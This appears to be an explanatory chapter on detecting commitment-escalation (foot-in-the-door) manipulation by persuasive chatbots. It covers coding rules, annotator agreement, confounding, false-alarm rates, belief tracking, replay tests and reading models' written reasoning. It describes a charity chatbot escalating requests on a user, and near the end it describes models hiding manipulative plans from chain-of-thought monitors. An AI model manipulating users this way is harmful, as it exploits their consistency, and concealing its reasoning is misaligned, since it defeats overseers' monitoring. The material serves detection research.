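Coding a conversation means recording its features by fixed rules, so that two people who read the same transcript get similar results. For commitment steps, a coder can record four things:

1. Every request the persuader makes, including requests to agree with an opinion. Open questions, such as "Where do you usually swim?", don't count.
2. The size of each request, from 1 to 5.
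3. Whether the persuader supports the request only by citing an earlier agreement.
4. The turn in which the persuader first discloses the final request.

On this scale, agreeing with an opinion or agreeing to hear more is a 1, and saying what one would do is a 2. A small act on the spot, such as giving an email address, is a 3. A single act that takes time or money is a 4, and a lasting commitment is a 5.

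Suppose the river charity wants people to look after a stretch of riverbank every month for a year. Its chatbot starts a ten-turn conversation with Tomas, who is reading a page about litter. The chatbot takes the odd-numbered turns, and Tomas agrees to everything.

| Turn | What the chatbot asks | Size | Only support is an earlier yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether litter on the riverbank bothers him | 1 | No |
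| 3 | Whether he would pick up a bottle he walked past, since litter bothers him | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | For his email address, to send him a map of the worst spots | 3 | No |
| 7 | To come to Saturday's clean-up, since he said he would pick up a bottle | 4 | Yes |
| 9 | To look after a stretch of bank every month for a year, since he is coming on Saturday | 5 | Yes |

The coder then counts the requests that are larger than anything Tomas has already agreed to, are supported only by an earlier yes, and come before he could learn what the final request is. Turns 3, 7 and 9 qualify, so the conversation scores 3. Turn 5 doesn't, because the map is a reason to give an email address.

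Here is an honest conversation with the same goal:

| Turn | What the chatbot asks | Size | Only support is an earlier yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether he would like to hear about looking after a stretch of bank every month for a year | 1 | No |
| 3 | What he wants to know, after explaining that the work takes two hours a month | No request | – |
| 5 | How far away he lives, after answering his question about insurance | No request | – |
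| 7 | To try Saturday's clean-up, to find out whether he likes the work | 4 | No |
| 9 | To take on a stretch of bank now, or decide after Saturday | 5 | No |

This conversation scores 0, even though its requests also grow from 1 to 4 to 5. The request in turn 7 is the same in both conversations, so a reviewer who read only that request would have no reason to treat them differently. A rule that checked only whether requests grow would flag both.

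Coders will disagree about how large a request is, because a Saturday morning is easier to give up for a retired neighbour than for a parent of small children. They can reduce the problem by ranking the requests within a conversation instead of comparing them across conversations. Implied citations of an earlier yes are harder to code. If the chatbot says "It's great to meet someone who cares!" and then asks for something, it is using the earlier yes without quoting it. One workable rule is to count such a remark if it would make no sense without the earlier answer.

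The score describes only how the persuader built the conversation, so it covers less than the four questions about honest sequences. It also misses steps spread over several chats, unless the charity groups the chats by account before anyone codes them.

### What labels on single messages miss

Most published detection work labels one message at a time. In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) labelled the 1,017 conversations in the *Persuasion for Good* collection, in which one online worker tried to persuade another to give some of their pay to Save the Children. The persuaders were people, so the results can show how well the labelling works but not how often models use the tactic.

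Three language models (Qwen3, Mistral-Small and Phi-4) separately labelled all 10,600 persuader messages. Each model gave every message one label, either one of 41 persuasion strategies or one of nine categories for messages that manage the conversation, such as greetings. Qwen3, the main annotator, labelled 45 messages (0.4%) as foot-in-the-door and 17 as door-in-the-face.

The true number of foot-in-the-door sequences may well be higher, because the annotator saw each message with up to five earlier turns and no later ones. An annotator who sees a small request can't tell whether a larger one will follow. When the larger request comes, the small one may be out of view, since five turns contain only two or three of the persuader's messages.

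Giving each message a single label can hide more uses of the tactic. A message that reminds someone of an earlier yes and also explains how the charity spends its money gets only one of those labels. Petrova and colleagues also class questions about whether the listener knows the charity, or usually donates, as conversation management. These questions make up about 10% of the persuaders' messages, and some could have started a yes-set.

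### How well annotators agree

The three models gave the same strategy label to only 34.1% of messages. Researchers usually report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two annotators would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose two annotators each find foot-in-the-door in 10 of 100 conversations, but only 5 of those are the same. They agree on 90 conversations (5 that both flag and 85 that neither flags), even though each rejects half of the other's flags. If each had flagged 10% at random, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the conversations. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

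In Petrova and colleagues' data, agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 for individual strategies, 0.44 to 0.62 when the strategies were grouped into 11 categories, and 0.66 to 0.75 for separating persuasion from conversation management. Common labels dominate these figures, so agreement on a label as rare as foot-in-the-door could be much better or much worse. The results for guilt are not encouraging. Qwen3 found an attempt to induce guilt in 104 conversations, Mistral-Small in 35 and Phi-4 in 36, but all three found it in only 16.

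An expert who checked 100 of Qwen3's labels accepted 84. This result is more favourable, but the expert saw the model's label before judging it, and people find it easier to accept a plausible label than to arrive at the same one independently.

Wei and colleagues report much higher reliability for the model that judged their courtroom arguments. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of its verdicts, with a kappa of 0.81. But this check covered only the 11 strategies they list as misaligned, so the model's accuracy on foot-in-the-door is unknown.

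The other differences also favour the higher figure. The judge answered a separate yes-or-no question about each strategy, with a definition and an example, which is easier than choosing one label from dozens. The sample was only 30 games, and the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts before giving their own.

Wei and colleagues also found that their judge could not reliably spot invented evidence when simply asked to look for it. Instead, they had it list the evidence each argument used and then the claims that matched nothing on the official list. To detect commitment sequences, a reviewer could similarly have a model extract every request, its size and the reason given for it, then use a short program to calculate the score. The charity would still have to compare the results with those of human coders who hadn't seen the model's answers.

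### Why commitment appeals accompany donations

In Petrova and colleagues' data, 63.5% of conversations with an appeal to commitment and consistency ended in a donation, compared with 51.2% of the others. The persuaders chose when to use these appeals and could see how the conversation was going, so we can't conclude that the appeals raised the donation rate by 12 percentage points.

Suppose that half of 1,000 listeners are warm towards the charity and half are cool. Whatever the persuader says, 70% of the warm listeners and 35% of the cool ones will donate. Persuaders ask for a commitment in 30% of conversations with warm listeners, because the moment seems right, but in 10% of conversations with cool ones.

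| | Warm listeners | Cool listeners | Share who donate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader asks for a commitment | 150 | 50 | 61% |
| Persuader doesn't ask | 350 | 450 | 50% |

The gap is 11 points, almost as large as the real one, even though asking for a commitment has no effect on anyone. The donation rate is higher in the first row because three quarters of its listeners were already warm.

Petrova and colleagues had Qwen3 rate each of the listener's messages for mood and interest in donating. The broader commitment category, which includes foot-in-the-door, predicted donations before they accounted for these ratings (p = 0.014) but not after (p = 0.454). Mood and interest were much stronger predictors than any category of strategy.

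Guilt showed the opposite pattern. When the persuader first tried to induce guilt late in the conversation, 15.6% of listeners donated, compared with 45.9% when it first tried early. As with Gemini's appeals to guilt, the persuaders that tried it late may already have been failing.

Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that their adjustment has a weakness, because they measured mood and interest during the conversation, partly after the persuader had asked for a commitment. If agreeing to something small makes people warmer, and warmth makes them donate, adjusting for warmth removes part of the tactic's effect. Replies immediately after a foot-in-the-door message were warmer than average, at 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.37 overall. This could be because the tactic made people warmer or because the persuader used it on people who were already warm. Only random assignment, as in the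 three-group experiment, can separate these explanations.

A reviewer should therefore code each conversation without reference to its outcome. People who know that Tomas signed up for a year may look harder for a trick, and a detector trained on conversations where persuasion succeeded may learn to recognise enthusiastic listeners rather than the tactic.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the tactic is rare. Suppose commitment escalation occurs in 2% of the charity's conversations. A detector catches 80% of these cases (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the other conversations (its specificity). Of 10,000 conversations:

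- 200 contain the tactic, and the detector flags 160 of them.
- 9,800 don't contain it, and the detector flags 5% of them, or 490.

The detector raises 650 flags, of which 160 are right. That is 24.6%, or about one in four.

| How common the tactic is | Share of flags that are right, 95% specificity | Share of flags that are right, 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of conversations | 7% | 29% |
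| 2% | 25% | 62% |
| 20% | 80% | 95% |

The same detector is therefore much more useful on a chatbot already under suspicion than on chatbots chosen at random. Cutting false alarms also helps more than catching extra cases. At 2% prevalence, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% would increase the share of flags that are correct from 25% to only 29%, whereas raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 62%.

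A charity could have a person read all 650 flagged conversations, which would take about 54 hours at five minutes each. Checking them with a second model would be cheaper. If the second model were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would keep 128 of the 160 correct flags and about 25 of the 490 false ones. But the two models are likely to misread many of the same conversations, such as tutorials with "Does that make sense?" after every step, so the second would remove fewer false flags than this.

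An auditor who only wants to know how common the tactic is doesn't have to identify each case. The overall rate can be recovered from the share of conversations flagged:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Here, that gives (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct 2%. But the estimate depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If the auditor thought it was 6% instead of 5%, the same flags would give an estimate of 0.7%.

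Human coders can estimate the detector's false alarms by reading a random sample of ordinary conversations. Missed cases are harder to find, because the 40 that the detector missed are spread among 9,350 unflagged conversations, and a random sample of 500 would contain about two. It takes less work to instruct the chatbot to use the tactic on test listeners and count how many of those cases the detector catches. This probably overstates sensitivity, though, because the tactic may be more obvious when the chatbot is told to use it than when it does so unasked.

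### Tracking belief during the conversation

A correct flag doesn't show that the tactic changed the listener's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o, which had a hidden aim in some groups. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then ran the transcripts through several existing methods for detecting manipulation. A yes-or-no check for unethical strategies, taken from PersuSafety, had a correlation of −0.02 with how far people's beliefs moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness had a reliable correlation, and it was weak (0.14).

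Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the belief change directly, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. Even these correlations may be inflated, because the researchers subtracted the same initial rating to calculate both the predicted and the actual change, so any error in that rating would make the two look more alike.

Listeners' messages are also a poor guide to whether they have been persuaded, at least when the listeners are models. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed models in small social networks where one or two tried to persuade the rest. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured every listener's belief from the probabilities it gave to seven possible answers. With GPT-4o and a single persuader, 53.4% of listeners moved at least a tenth of the scale towards the persuader's side and ended up on it,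 but only 0.18% of listeners' messages announced a reversal.

The two percentages measure different things, since a listener that changes its mind may say so in only one of many messages. Still, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* gives good reason to measure beliefs separately from what listeners write. The same may well apply to people, because a visitor who types "OK, sure" could be convinced or just polite.

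Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took such measurements from people in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. Participants discussed a claim with GPT-5, usually for four turns, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. The researchers sorted 84 participants' ratings into two patterns. Forty-four people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the model's position. The other 40 moved about 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted part of the way back.

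A series of small commitments might produce a steadier rise, with a step after each yes. These records don't test the tactic, because GPT-5 was only arguing for claims. For the river charity, a better question would be how likely the listener is to volunteer.

Reporting a belief is itself a small commitment, as in the petition experiments, and here listeners report one after every message. Someone who has just answered 70 may be reluctant to answer 40 a minute later. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions can change people's behaviour and can encourage them to keep their answers stable. In a study of commitment tactics, the questions could create the effect the researchers want to measure.

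To check whether repeated questioning itself affects listeners' answers, researchers can question half of them after every message and the other half only at the end, then compare the two groups' final answers. Or they can ask each listener only once, after a randomly chosen message, so that no one has a previous answer to stick to. With 500 listeners and five messages, about 100 people would answer after each message, and the averages would show how the group's opinion changed. But they wouldn't show whether an individual moved gradually or all at once.

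### Replaying a conversation with changes

A replay test takes a finished conversation, changes something in it, and has a model continue from there. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) used this test to study how people's messages affect an AI assistant. The researchers kept the earlier conversation and the assistant the same, rewrote one message from the human participant, and checked whether the assistant's next message contained a particular kind of response. They changed only one message because fully simulated participants had produced conversations unlike the human ones.

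The charity could use the same method to find out whether its chatbot's requests depend on earlier agreements. It would make two copies of Tomas's first conversation up to turn 4. In one, he says he would pick up a bottle, and in the other he says "I love walking there", which is just as friendly but commits him to nothing. The chatbot then continues both. If it asks for something larger more often after the commitment, the increase is due to his commitment rather than his friendliness.

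Each conversation appears in both versions, so only pairs with different results help show whether the commitment matters. Suppose the charity replays 200 conversations. In 140, the chatbot makes a larger request in both versions or in neither. In 42, it does so only after the commitment, and in 18 only after the friendly remark. The commitment has raised the rate of larger requests by (42 − 18) ÷ 200 = 12 percentage points. McNemar's test compares the 60 mismatched pairs. If the commitment made no difference, they would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur only about 0.3% of the time.

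This version of the test needs no simulated person, because the chatbot under investigation continues the conversation itself. It shows whether the chatbot waits for the person to agree before asking for more. An honest chatbot might do that too, since it is reasonable to invite only people who seem willing, so the coder still has to check the reasons the chatbot gives.

Finding out whether the early agreements influenced the listener is harder. The obvious method is to remove them, make the final request again and see whether the answer changes. But Tomas can't repeat the conversation without remembering the first one, so a model has to stand in for him. Ordinary model listeners can be very easy to persuade. When Moore and colleagues had a persuader only repeat that a claim was true (or false), these listeners changed their views more than they did in response to GPT-5's arguments. Among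 six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked first or second with two kinds of model listener, but last with a third kind that kept explicit track of related beliefs.

Removing three small requests from the river conversation also removes three mentions of litter. A listener that responds to repetition might then be less willing to volunteer because it heard about litter less often, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the change to the lost commitments. They should replace each small request with a neutral message of similar length on the same subject. They also have to rewrite later remarks such as "since you said you'd pick up a bottle", which would otherwise refer to something that never happened.

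*Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) generated alternative messages for persuaders in donation conversations and used a model to predict the resulting donations, which nobody was actually asked to make. The best version was predicted to bring in $508.78 in total, $31.16 more than a version that ignored the causal links between strategies and listeners' responses. Replays of this kind are useful for choosing which sequences to test on people.

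### Reading the model's plans

Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, and an operator can often read it even though the listener can't. If a chatbot's reasoning includes "Get a small yes before mentioning the monthly commitment", the operator can be fairly sure why it asked its first question.

In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) had 13 models write down their thoughts before every reply in four-turn conversations with a simulated user. A judge model read both the thoughts and the replies and scored them for 15 manipulative strategies. Foot-in-the-door was not one of the 15, but the results show when other strategies tended to appear. On average, vague language and attempts to reframe the user's view came early, invented facts and false authority in the middle, and emotional blackmail towards the end.

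Yue and colleagues interpret this as a staged progression, but averages over 13,000 conversations can't establish one. The averages would look the same if some conversations contained only the early strategies and others only the late ones. To show that models move from one stage to the next, the researchers would have to count how often both stages occur in the same conversation, in that order. A detector for commitment steps also has to look for the steps in order within each conversation.

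A persuader's written plan can also include tactics that the listener never sees. In the agent networks, only 72.7% of the persuasive principles in the persuaders' plans appeared in the messages they sent. Commitment was among the principles most often left out. An auditor who counted only the plans would therefore find more attempts at commitment than listeners received.

A model's written reasoning can also understate its use of the tactic. Some of Wei and colleagues' prosecutors used strategies that their own reasoning had ruled out. A model that learned from sales conversations to start with easy questions might never write down a reason for doing so. And if a developer penalised models for writing plans to use the tactic, they might learn to leave out the plans but keep asking the questions. A written plan to win small agreements first is therefore strong evidence of the tactic, but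 the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model isn't using it.
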